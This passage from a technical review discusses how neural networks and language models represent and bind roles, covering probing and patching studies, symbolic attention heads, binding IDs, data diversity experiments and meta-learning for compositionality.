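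Success on withheld pairs is therefore much better evidence of systematic binding, provided that it exceeds what elimination could achieve. Suppose the test list is A M C D Q W, and the formula was fitted without A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. A decoder that can place M, Q and W has three letters left for three positions. These can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a random guess places all three correctly one time in six. With *n* withheld pairs, the chance is 1/*n*! (1/2 for two pairs, 1/24 for four). Success on a single withheld pair provides no evidence, because only one letter and one position remain and the guess is always right.

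Most of the networks passed. The exceptions were the ordinary transformer trained to interleave lists, the earliest layer of some of the language models, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. In GPT-OSS, the formula beat this baseline on every other task, but its accuracy on arithmetic was only 43 per cent on validation problems with two withheld pairs, below the 50 per cent achievable by elimination.

The results for full stops depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needs. In the three language models for which McCoy and colleagues tuned the penalty, accuracy on withheld pairs was zero without it and between 86 and 90 per cent with it. The positive results still stand, because no penalty could help the formula predict codes that have no regularity. But a failure, such as the one in arithmetic, may be due to the analysis rather than the network.

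McCoy and colleagues withheld these pairs only from the formula, not from the networks' training. The reversing networks had processed C in third place many times, and GPT-OSS must have been trained on a vast number of sentences with the test nouns as subjects. The experiment therefore shows that a network's codes for pairs it was trained on follow a common rule, but not that a network will produce the right code for a new pair, which is what the otter test requires.

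### Similar states for opposite meanings

An earlier study seems to contradict these findings. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied four models trained only to predict words: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. They measured how similar each model's internal state for a sentence such as "The lawyer saved the author" was to its state for two variations. "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same meaning but different grammar, while "The author saved the lawyer" has the same grammar but the opposite meaning.

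In all four models, the state for the original sentence was closer to the state for the sentence with the opposite meaning. People who rated the same pairs for similarity judged that sentence to be less similar to the original.

Overall similarity depends on everything a state contains, so information about roles could be present but have little effect on it. Denning and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 1,200 sentences in twelve grammatical forms, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and the same recipient, then tested them on grammatical forms left out of training. Random guessing would be right half the time, and most classifiers scored below 60 per cent. The best, for one layer of GPT-2, averaged between 59 and 67 per cent, but its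 accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on which forms were left out.

They had more success with attention heads, the units in each layer that set how much information each token takes from the others. They could run this test only on BERT, where tokens can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. A classifier using the attention weights of BERT's best head was right 79 per cent of the time. In most of the grammatical forms, the verb's attention weight was higher for the person acting than for the person acted on, wherever they came in the sentence. Denning and colleagues did not edit this head, so it is unclear whether BERT's predictions depend on it.

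The conflict with DISCOVER is smaller than it seems. For three of the four models, Denning and colleagues took their main measurements at the full stop, where McCoy and colleagues found that a code based on word order fits better than one based on grammar. Such a code would produce the similarities that Denning and colleagues observed. "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" have three of their five words in the same places. The passive sentence has two extra words, so none of its words matches a word in the active sentences in position counted from both ends. The full stop's representation could therefore contain all the information needed to work out who saved whom, but encode it differently for active and passive sentences.

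The classifiers may also have missed some information. They were linear, meaning that they added up weighted activations and compared the total with a threshold. For the models' states, they used the difference between the activations for two sentences. If a unit has the value 1 when the man gives the milk and −1 when the woman does, the difference is 0 when the giver is the same and 2 or −2 when it changes, depending on the order of the sentences. No single threshold separates 0 from both 2 and −2. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that a linear classifier could miss information stored in other forms, but they note that such classifiers have found many other concepts in language models. A linear classifier also succeeded with BERT's attention weights, so this kind of test can work.

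The comparison with people is also somewhat uneven, because people gave deliberate ratings while the researchers measured the models' internal states. The study is good evidence that roles have little influence on the overall similarity of these states, but weaker evidence that the models do not represent roles, especially since GPT-OSS responded to edits of roles across all its tokens.

### Telling stored information from used information

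These disagreements arise partly because researchers use different tests and standards of evidence. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (Cao and Wang, 2026) proposes a common procedure, BOUNDED-RS. A researcher states what a network is supposed to represent, then tests whether that information can be decoded and whether the network uses it. The procedure returns one of four verdicts.

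| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | The tests found no reliable sign of the proposed representation. |
| Present-only | The information can be decoded, but there is not enough evidence that the network uses it. |
| Causal-use | The information can be decoded, and editing it changes the output as predicted. |
| Undetermined | The evidence is incomplete, conflicting or too close to call. |

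An edit may change a network's output only because it puts the network into a state that never occurs naturally, or because it improves the network's answers in general rather than affecting roles specifically. Cao and Wang therefore compare each edit with the most effective of several control edits, such as one that moves information about the wrong role. They also check that the edited states resemble natural ones and that the effects occur on the sentences where the explanation predicts them. They set the thresholds in advance, using networks they had trained or modified so that the correct verdict for each was known.

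Cao and Wang tested the procedure on 96 sets of seven artificial sentences. The sentences in each set differ in controlled ways. For example, the person who acts is replaced, the two people's roles are swapped, or the adjectives that describe them are swapped. They trained a small T5 model on 64 of the sets to translate sentences into logical forms, and it then translated every sentence in the other 32 correctly.

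In one of the sets, transferring role information between matched sentences had the predicted effect with a score of 0.512, compared with 0.181 for the strongest control, and the difference of 0.331 exceeds the threshold of 0.245. Removing the role information damaged the output more than a general disruption did, and inserting it from an easier sentence with the same meaning also had the predicted effect. Across all the sets, the average advantage of the transfer was 0.337. The verdict for role-filler binding was Causal-use, as it was for five separately trained copies of the model and for a larger version of T5. On selected sentences from SLOG, two of three copies received Causal-use and the third Undetermined.

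Cao and Wang measured the procedure's reliability by applying it to 41 cases in which they knew whether the network used the information. The network did not use it in 34 of them.

| Rule for concluding that a network uses information | False conclusions in the 34 unused cases | Correct conclusions in the 7 used cases |
|---|---|---|
| It can be decoded | 13 | 7 |
| Editing it changes the output, without the further checks | 7 | 7 |
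| Full procedure | 1 | 7 |

The full procedure was therefore much more cautious and still missed no real use, although it returned Undetermined in 6 of the 41 cases. In this collection, assuming that the network uses whatever a probe can decode would have been wrong in more than a third of the cases where the network did not use the information. That proportion may not hold elsewhere, since Cao and Wang selected the cases.

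The procedure is least reliable at recognising information that a network stores but does not use, which is the distinction it is most needed for. In a separate check of the rule for role-filler binding, it wrongly classified one of two networks of this kind as Causal-use. All the experiments used T5, and nearly all used artificial sentences from a single generator.

Cao and Wang also looked for evidence of a rival explanation, in which the network relies on geometric patterns spread across its states or processing steps instead of on signals for particular roles. They found none. But they defined three types of pattern in advance, and only one qualified for the final test. They explicitly limit their conclusion to the patterns they searched for.

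Cao and Wang's experiment comes closer to testing new combinations than DISCOVER does. T5's training on the task included passive sentences and sentences with relative clauses, but never a passive sentence with a relative clause. All six sets that combined the two were in the test, and T5 translated them correctly. However, Cao and Wang do not report separately whether T5 used the same role information for those six sets. T5 had also probably read many such sentences in its original training.

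### Structured codes without generalisation

Networks trained on COGS often failed when "hedgehog" appeared in a new role, which is puzzling if so many networks have systematic codes. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic codes only for the combinations they encounter, as in their example of word2vec trained without the word "queen". A network could then pass every DISCOVER test on familiar pairs and still fail when "hedgehog" first appears as an object.

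McCoy and colleagues offer this as a possibility and leave open whether it applies to networks more complex than a lookup table. A transformer computes its state for "hedgehog" as an object from the word's vector and the surrounding words, using the same weights as for "cat", rather than looking up a separate vector for each pair. So the result is not arbitrary in the way a missing table entry would be. But the computation is complicated enough that a word vector that works well in one role may give a poor result in another, particularly if nothing in training pushed it towards the vectors of other nouns. Lake and Baroni's networks had this problem with "jump", whose state stayed far from those for "walk" and "run".

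The code could also be correct while later parts of the network are unable to use it. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) provides evidence that this can happen during in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. If the examples pair 2 with 6 and 5 with 15, a model could infer the hidden rule, multiplication by 3, and apply it to the next number, or it could use a shortcut based on similar examples.

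One study compared ordinary transformers with versions that had a bottleneck, which encouraged them to infer the hidden variables before making a prediction. The bottleneck learned to extract these variables, but the later layers had difficulty using them, and the modified transformers generally did no better than the ordinary ones on inputs unlike the training data. A probe of the bottleneck would have found the right information but given a misleading impression of how well the model would perform on new inputs.

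In the 2024 workshop paper *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, Seijin Kobayashi and colleagues studied a related problem using tasks built from a common set of components. Their transformers struggled with new combinations of these components, even though the architecture could in principle handle them. The transformers succeeded only when the researchers added a bottleneck that separated working out the task from carrying it out. A bottleneck generally did not help in the other setting, so separating the two steps is not a reliable remedy by itself.

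Withholding a pair from the network's own training could help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could train a network on data in which "hedgehog" is never an object, fit the tensor product formula to the pairs it has seen, and use the formula to predict the code for hedgehog-as-object. They could then replace the network's own code with the predicted one. If the network then answered correctly, the original fault would lie in how it formed the code. If it still answered incorrectly, and the same substitution worked for familiar pairs, the fault would more likely lie in the layers that read the code.

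## How role-tracking circuits work and what training data produce them

McCoy and colleagues could change what GPT-OSS treated as the subject of a sentence, but their edits did not show which parts of the model compute the roles. Other researchers have traced that computation step by step in simpler tasks, where a role can be just "the item that gets repeated". They have also trained small networks from scratch to learn which data produce it.

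### An ABA pattern inside a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models prompts like this one, which the model has to complete:

- iac ilege iac
- ptest yi ptest
- ks ixe …

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Other prompts used the pattern ABB. The prompts used random tokens from the model's vocabulary, so knowing which tokens usually occur together doesn't help. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B answered 95 per cent of these problems correctly. Yang and colleagues attribute its success to three kinds of attention head, in early, middle and late layers.

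Symbol abstraction heads act on the third token of each complete line. The query from the second "iac" matches the key of the first "iac", so the head retrieves the value from that position. This value mainly encodes where the first "iac" stands in its line, with little about which token it is. The vector at the second "iac" then carries something like "same as the first item", and so does the vector at the second "ptest". Yang and colleagues treat this shared content as a variable, A. In an ABB line, the third token matches the second and receives B instead. The Abstractor was designed to work this way, but Llama was not.

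Symbolic induction heads act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last token of each complete line, find the variable A both times, and predict that the next variable is A. Ordinary induction heads, which were already known, continue literal sequences by finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. In Llama, the two types were mostly different heads, as a head's scores on the two measures were only weakly correlated (r = 0.13).

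Retrieval heads then turn the variable back into a token. They attend to the token that fills A in the unfinished line, "ks", and copy it to the output.

### Patching and removing the heads

To test this account, Yang and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another, a technique known as patching. A second prompt, "ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks …", follows ABB, so its answer is also "ks". The complete lines of both prompts end in "iac" and "ptest", but these tokens fill A in the ABA prompt and B in the ABB prompt. If certain heads carry only the variable, copying their outputs from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should make the model repeat the second item of "ks ixe" and answer "ixe". Neither prompt's own answer is "ixe", so the patch could not have produced it by carrying over a finished answer.

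They scored each patch by how far it moved the model's preference towards the predicted token:

s = (score of "ixe" − score of "ks") with the patch − (score of "ixe" − score of "ks") without it

Patching had its effect in early layers at the third token of each complete line and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the account predicts for the abstraction and induction heads respectively. The test for retrieval heads kept the rule the same and swapped only the two tokens of the unfinished line. Patching then had its effect in later layers. In each case, a small minority of the heads produced the effect.

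Yang and colleagues also disabled heads in order of their scores. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero, whereas disabling low-scoring heads from the same layers had a comparable effect only once almost every head was disabled. The model therefore depends on the high-scoring heads for this task.

The variables are not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were similar mainly when the variable was the same, but they also kept some information about the particular token. Yang and colleagues conclude that Llama approximates symbol processing, which is closer to limitivism than to implementationalism. They suggest that this remaining token information might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

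They found the same three kinds of head in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, including on letter-string and word analogies. The evidence from the older GPT-2 models was ambiguous. The circuit also seems to be present before a model uses it well. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced it in three model families as the number of examples in the prompt grew. With one example, accuracy was 17 per cent, but patching in activations from prompts with more examples raised it to 88 per cent.

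### Binding IDs

A retrieval head can find "ks" only if the model has recorded that "ks" fills the A role. Yang and colleagues assume that models do this with binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed binding IDs in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* to explain how models link entities to their attributes.

In "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", the model would attach one ID to both "Pete" and "jam" and another to both "Ann" and "pie". Each ID is a vector that the model apparently adds to the token's own vector. When asked what Ann loves, the model looks up Ann's ID and retrieves the attribute with the same ID. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the activations of the two attributes. The model still linked each attribute to its original entity, so the link depends on a label inside the activation, not on the activation's position.

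Binding IDs use addition, whereas Smolensky's scheme uses multiplication. Addition is enough here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. If the model summed all four labelled vectors, the result would be the same whether Pete loved jam or pie. An ID also carries less information than a role such as "agent". It records that Ann and pie belong together, but not which one loves the other.

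### Where binding breaks

Much of the early evidence came from prompts with two or three pairs, and suggested that models find an answer by its place in the order. If Ann is in the second pair, the answer is the second food. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this on longer lists and found that models also use two other mechanisms. In the lexical mechanism, the model looks for the pair that contains "Ann". In the reflexive mechanism, the model follows a pointer to the answer that it computed earlier.

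They designed prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. The original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, in that order, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They replaced the activations at the original prompt's last token with those from the second prompt.

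| What the patched activations carry | Answer to the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Position: the second group | jam |
| Lexical: the group containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

With 20 groups, position largely determined the answer at the start and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of a small Gemma model's behaviour. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, as if the model had stored the position only approximately. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) replicates this difference between the edges and the middle.

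The other two mechanisms partly make up for the blur, and how much the model uses each one depends on word order. The vector at "pie" can store that Ann came before it, but the vector at "Ann" cannot store anything about "pie", which comes later. So the model relies more on the reflexive pointer to answer "Who loves pie?"

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three mechanisms in a formula that scores each group. It adds the height of a bell curve centred on the position signal, a bonus if the lexical mechanism selects that group, and another if the reflexive one does. On a scale where 1 means identical, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than treating every group as equally likely (0.50). The same mixture appeared in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters (weights).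 When the researchers put unrelated sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the position signal blurred further, which may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

Models also differ in how many pairs they can handle. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) defines capacity as the number of pairs at which recall has fallen halfway to chance. Among 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as size to the power 0.82, so doubling the size multiplied capacity by about 1.8. In a coarser test that included larger models, capacity followed size less closely. The Pythia models stayed between three and six pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5 with 3 billion reached 24, the most the test could measure. Models with newer training recipes had a higher median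 capacity in that test (16 pairs against 3). The finer measurements showed no such effect after accounting for size, but they included only three recent models.

A model can answer wrongly while still holding the correct link in its internal state. In *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), models saw eight pairs of a noun and an action, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. When the models answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the right action about 32 per cent of the time on average, against 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight. In a related set-up, shifting the model's state towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. So some of these errors arise when the model reads a binding, not when it forms one. A version of this repair with fixed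 settings did little for four other small models.

In most of these tests, the facts stay the same throughout the prompt. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examines how models update a binding when objects change places, but only for lettered boxes and a single swap.

### Training networks on ABA patterns from scratch

Language models learn from so much text that it is hard to tell which feature of it produced these circuits. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained their own networks so they could control the data. Earlier, *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reported that even a two-layer model can learn to continue abstract patterns.

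Li and Webb's main network was a transformer with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 and about 90 million weights. Each prompt had one complete example and two more tokens, such as "cat dog cat, fox hen", and the network had to supply the sixth token, "fox". The actual tokens were arbitrary codes. Three heads in an early layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads, but the network did not develop symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, it held the last two tokens in separate parts of its state, one for each role, and later layers rotated that state to move the token the rule called for into the part that the output layer reads.

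Li and Webb's main measure is a role swap. They averaged the network's activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and, separately, over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Then they took a new ABA prompt and, in every layer, subtracted the ABA average at the third token and added the ABB average, leaving the prompt's tokens unchanged. If the network represents the role separately from the token that fills it, it should now follow ABB and answer "hen". The flip rate is the proportion of prompts for which this happens.

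| What varied | Least diverse data | Flip rate | Most diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The networks trained on only 200 prompts memorised them and failed on new ones, so the low flip rate is expected. Pattern length confounds the comparison of rules, because the ten rules were also longer, at five tokens each.

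The most informative results come from tying tokens to one role, which Li and Webb call role-token bias. At 100 per cent bias, half the vocabulary appeared only as A and the other half only as B. If "cat" is always A and "dog" always B, a network can learn that "cat" in third place means "answer with the fourth token" and "dog" in third place means "answer with the fifth". It never has to compare the third token with the two before it. This shortcut is right on every prompt from the training distribution, and accuracy there stayed near ceiling at every level of bias. Only the flip rate showed that the networks had stopped representing roles separately from tokens.

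To test whether this affected behaviour, Li and Webb swapped the roles, so that tokens that had always been A now appeared as B and vice versa. In "dog cat dog, hen fox", the rule gives "hen", but the shortcut relies on "dog" being in third place and gives "fox". Networks with a vocabulary of 100 passed this test when trained without bias and failed it when trained with complete bias, a difference that an ordinary test would not have shown.

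Networks with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test at every level of bias, including 100 per cent. Exclusive roles in the training data therefore make the shortcut possible but don't force a network to use it. This is probably because the shortcut requires learning a role for every token, which takes more work as the vocabulary grows, whereas comparing two tokens works for a vocabulary of any size.

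Longer training can also replace a shortcut. The flip rates for vocabulary size and number of rules were measured when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had stopped improving. This resembles grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples begins to generalise after much more training. A network with only half a million weights skipped the early phase. With 50 tokens, its flip rate was 96 per cent when it first reached high accuracy, compared with 0 per cent for the larger network at the same point. Li and Webb attribute this to the small network lacking the capacity for the shortcut.

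A network with a low flip rate may still have information about roles. The swap adds the same vector for every token, so it would miss a network that encodes the role of "cat" differently from the role of "dog". However, that network would have an atomic code, and we could not expect it to extend that code to new tokens.

### Networks without attention

Attention compares tokens, so it seems well suited to finding repetitions. Using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, Li and Webb tested which features of the transformer matter by removing several of them. One version had separate weights for each position in most of its calculations, another used the same vector as query, key and value, and a third replaced the dot product between queries and keys with a small learned network. The flip rate was 100 per cent in the first two versions and about 90 per cent in the third.

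They then trained a multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers without attention that receives every prompt token at once. Its flip rate was 100 per cent in all five runs. It responded to role-token bias and vocabulary size much as the transformer did, but needed about twice as many training steps to reach its best accuracy.

Li and Webb conclude that diverse data, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. Their evidence supports this for training sets of five million prompts. Purpose-built networks such as the ESBN learned similar rules from a handful of images. These findings are compatible because an ordinary network with enough varied data can learn what a designer would otherwise have to build in.

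The perceptron result is also somewhat weaker than the matching score suggests. A perceptron has no separate state for the third token, so Li and Webb had to add their vector to the network's entire state. This could have changed later steps of the calculation as well as the role of one token. They leave open how the perceptron implements the rule.

They repeated the main comparisons on a binding task, with prompts such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". They swapped the binding ID of the queried person, and the flip rate was 100 per cent for both the transformer and the perceptron. It fell to 44 per cent when each token was always an entity or always an attribute, and to 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five.

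### When verbs keep to one side

Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, had already found a similar effect in behaviour. They used a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command has two halves, as in "squat twice and crawl opposite left". One verb, say "squat", never appeared before "and" in training, but always appeared there in the test. (In commands joined by "after", they reversed the sides, so "squat" did occur at the start of some training commands.)

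They varied the mix of verbs in the half where "squat" was allowed and measured it by its entropy, H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), where p(v) is the proportion of commands in that half with verb *v*. The entropy is 0 bits if the verb is always "squat", 1 bit for two equally common verbs, 2 bits for four and 3 bits for all eight.

Accuracy rose with entropy in transformers, recurrent networks and convolutional networks, which process a sequence through a sliding window. All three did badly at 1 bit of entropy. At 2 bits, the transformer was close to 100 per cent accurate when all eight verbs occurred in unequal proportions, but only about 80 per cent accurate when four verbs occurred equally often. Accuracy therefore depends on more than entropy, and it helps if every verb occurs at least occasionally.

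Low entropy in this experiment is much like high role-token bias in Li and Webb's. At 0 bits, "squat" always fills one half and the other seven verbs always fill the other. At 3 bits, "squat" is still confined to one half, but the other verbs can fill either. This is the situation of the girl who has heard "otter" in only one position but other nouns in both. The networks could extend the pattern to "squat" when enough other verbs appeared in both halves to show that the halves work alike.

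Wold and colleagues varied the number of different training commands from 3,000 to 6,000 and found no effect on accuracy. Li and Webb found a strong effect of quantity, but over a much wider range, from 200 to 100,000 prompts, so the findings are compatible. In Wold and colleagues' experiments, larger networks did no better at low entropy. A permutation-equivariant network, which is built to treat verbs as interchangeable, succeeded at every entropy level, even 0 bits.

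### Answering from the wrong slot

A network trained on too little variety can fail in a specific way. In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) trained transformers with 6,000 to 10,000 weights on a world of two objects, left and right, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. This gives 4⁴ = 256 possible situations, few enough to test every one. The networks learned to answer questions about the left object's colour and shape and the right object's colour, but Ootani withheld every question about the right object's shape.

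Some networks received the situation in words, some as a separate code for each attribute, and some as a mixed code in which the attributes were hard to tell apart. On the withheld question, all of them finished at or below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, with averages from 14.6 to 22.7 per cent.

In the networks with separate codes, a probe could recover the right object's shape about 95 per cent of the time. Yet when the two shapes differed, these networks named the left object's shape in 71 to 87 per cent of cases. Ootani confirmed the error by changing each object's shape in the input. The answer usually changed to match the left object's new shape, but changes to the right object had almost no systematic effect. The networks had learned to answer "shape" questions from the left slot because those questions had only ever been about the left object. Networks that received words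 failed differently, as their final state no longer contained the answer in a form the probe could read.

When Ootani then moved a fifth of the withheld questions into training, networks with easily readable codes scored between 82 and 96 per cent on the rest, while those with the mixed code scored 48 per cent. The form of the input affected how quickly a network learned the combination from examples, but no form let it learn the combination without them. Ootani had also reported that sharing weights between attributes helped and that some networks briefly generalised early in training, but withdrew both claims after further checks.

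These failures are weak evidence about what transformers can do in general. The training data included three of the four kinds of question, and a network could answer those three by learning each separately. With two objects and two attributes, very little in the data favoured a general rule for combining them.

### From two roles to ordinary language

All these training experiments use very few roles, so the networks have little to represent. In Li and Webb's main task, the network only has to distinguish repeating the first item from repeating the second. A perfect flip rate shows that the network stores this distinction in the same way for many different tokens, but not that it has a general method of binding that would extend to a third role or to one role nested inside another. Li and Webb's networks also did not develop two of the three kinds of head found in language models. They suspect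 that developing them would take more varied rules and more uncertainty about which one applies, but they have not tested this.

Results on small tasks have misled researchers before. The position mechanism explained language models' answers well when a list had two or three groups, but tests with longer lists showed that it was only part of the explanation.

Roles are also harder to identify in language than in a pattern like ABA, where a network can find the role by checking whether two tokens match. In "the author was saved by the lawyer", who acts depends on the grammar and the verb, so a network cannot identify the actor by matching tokens. Yang and colleagues' word analogies require somewhat more than matching, but their prompts are still short and regular.

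It is unclear where ordinary text falls on these measures of diversity. Many English nouns appear as both subjects and objects, which should favour separate roles. But names and adjectives rarely swap roles, and "Alice" is hardly ever an attribute. By Li and Webb's measure, text about people and their qualities has a strong role-token bias, yet language models trained on it develop binding IDs. The size of the vocabulary may compensate for the bias, as it did in the reversed test. Checking this would require knowing how often each word fills each role in the training data, and Wold and colleagues note that this information is generally unavailable for real text.

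*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) offers some evidence that training data affect binding beyond these pattern tasks. It compares models trained on text alone with models also trained on images, using text-only prompts that describe up to eight objects. The models trained on text alone mainly retrieved objects by position, while those also trained on images mainly matched content.

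## Training networks specifically to compose

Li and Webb's networks learned to represent roles separately from tokens without being trained to do so directly, because their training data were varied enough. Researchers can also make composition the training task. The best-known attempt is meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), in which a network is trained on thousands of small invented languages. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported that MLC gave an ordinary transformer human-like systematicity, and that this met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

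### One episode

MLC divides training into episodes. Each episode has its own grammar, a set of rules for translating made-up words into rows of coloured circles. Four of the words stand for single colours, and three are functions that repeat or rearrange colours. The network receives 14 study examples and a query as one string, without the rules, and has to produce the circles for the query.

The table shows a shortened episode with the rules that Lake and Baroni also taught to people.

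| Study example | Output | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| dax | RED | |
| wif | GREEN | |
| lug | BLUE | |
| zup | YELLOW | |
| dax fep | RED RED RED | "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times. |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN | "Blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second. |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED | "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | BLUE GREEN RED GREEN | "Kiki" applies last. |

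Suppose the query is "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". "Dax blicket zup" gives RED YELLOW RED, and "zup fep" gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW. "Kiki" swaps the two halves, so the answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. In the study examples, "zup" has only appeared by itself, like "jump" in SCAN, so the network has to use the word in roles the word has not filled in this episode.

In the next episode "dax" may mean green, or it may be a function. Storing its meaning in the weights would therefore be useless, and the network has to work it out from the study examples each time. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, write the general objective as finding the weights θ that maximise

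p_θ(correct output | study examples, query)

across many episodes. Lake and Baroni used 100,000 episodes and a transformer with about 1.4 million weights. They then froze the weights, so anything the network learns about a test grammar exists only in its activations.

### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni gave the task to people recruited online, 25 of whom passed the attention checks. The participants studied the 14 examples in stages, then answered ten queries with the examples still on the screen. The network's figures below come from answers sampled according to the probabilities it assigned them.

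| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the output was longer than in any study example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that turned each word into exactly one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the colours in the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The close match in the first row is largely by design. In training, Lake and Baroni replaced a fifth of the correct answers with typical human mistakes of the two kinds in the table. They chose that proportion to reflect people's accuracy. A hand-written symbolic model that made the same kinds of mistakes predicted people's answers about as well as the network did.

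MLC did better than that model on a second task, in which 29 people guessed the meanings of seven commands without any examples. But the network had again trained on other participants' answers.

The network's most probable answers are better evidence about its systematicity than its randomly sampled ones. In the best of ten training runs, the most probable answer was correct for every query. A transformer of the same design, trained in the usual way on just the 14 study examples, answered none correctly in any of ten runs.

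### SCAN and COGS with shuffled meanings

To apply MLC to SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni made episodes by shuffling the meanings of words in the existing training sets. "Jump" might mean WALK in one episode and RUN in another, and the study examples showed which meaning applied.

Meta-learning raised the transformer's accuracy on SCAN's "jump" split from 0.7 to 99.8 per cent. On the 18 lexical cases in COGS, which put known words into new positions, it raised accuracy from 93.9 to 99.1 per cent. But MLC scored zero on SCAN's length split and on all three COGS cases that require a new sentence structure.

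Lake and Baroni also chose which words could exchange meanings in the shuffling. For COGS, they put 406 common nouns into one group, so the training itself gave the network plenty of evidence that nouns are interchangeable. Chakravarthy and colleagues' shared label gave similar evidence for SCAN's verbs. Lake and Baroni think a learner could plausibly discover these groups from how words are distributed in text, but their experiment did not require the network to do so.

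### Learning in the weights and learning in the activations

To explain why practice on some grammars helps with others, Russin and colleagues distinguish two learning processes in the same network. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights over many episodes. The inner loop is the procedure the trained network uses to work out a new grammar from its study examples while the weights stay fixed.

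A test episode is a familiar type of puzzle for the outer loop, but its query is a new combination for the inner loop, since "zup" has never come before "fep". The network can therefore go beyond its examples in the inner loop while staying within its training distribution in the outer loop. Fodor and Pylyshyn may have been right that training only picks up statistical regularities, but those regularities could include a procedure for composing.

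Irie and Lake build a general defence of neural networks on this idea. They argue that earlier networks failed at composition because they had neither an incentive to learn it nor a chance to practise it. Conventional training scores a network on its training examples, which it can get entirely right without being able to recombine their parts. They give the same explanation for catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The usual objective measures performance only on the current task, so it does not penalise the network for forgetting the previous one.

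Russin and colleagues raise the possibility that human compositionality is also an inner-loop ability, and that people compose well only in domains for which evolution or experience has prepared them. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that no child practises on 100,000 artificial grammars, but they point out that children's ability to combine functions changes between infancy and preschool, and that children become better at learning words as they grow.

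Language models may get similar practice from ordinary text. A document can introduce a new term and then use it in several combinations, so a model that learns the term from context will predict the later words better. Russin and colleagues therefore interpret pretraining as a form of meta-learning. Goodale and Mascarenhas are sceptical, because GPT-4 got only 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task despite its pretraining. That figure is from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current models.

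### Combining movements on a grid

In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether MLC also works outside language. Their puzzles show coloured objects on a ten-by-ten grid before and after a change. The rules for the change differ from episode to episode. In one episode, objects of a particular shape might rotate, those of a particular colour might move one cell to the right, and those with a particular neighbour might grow to the left.

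The network sees six examples with one change and six with two changes at once. It then has to predict what happens to an object that meets all three conditions. Mondorf and colleagues also kept some sets of three changes out of training. For example, a network might be trained on combining a move, a rotation and a reflection, but tested on a move, a rotation and an extension.

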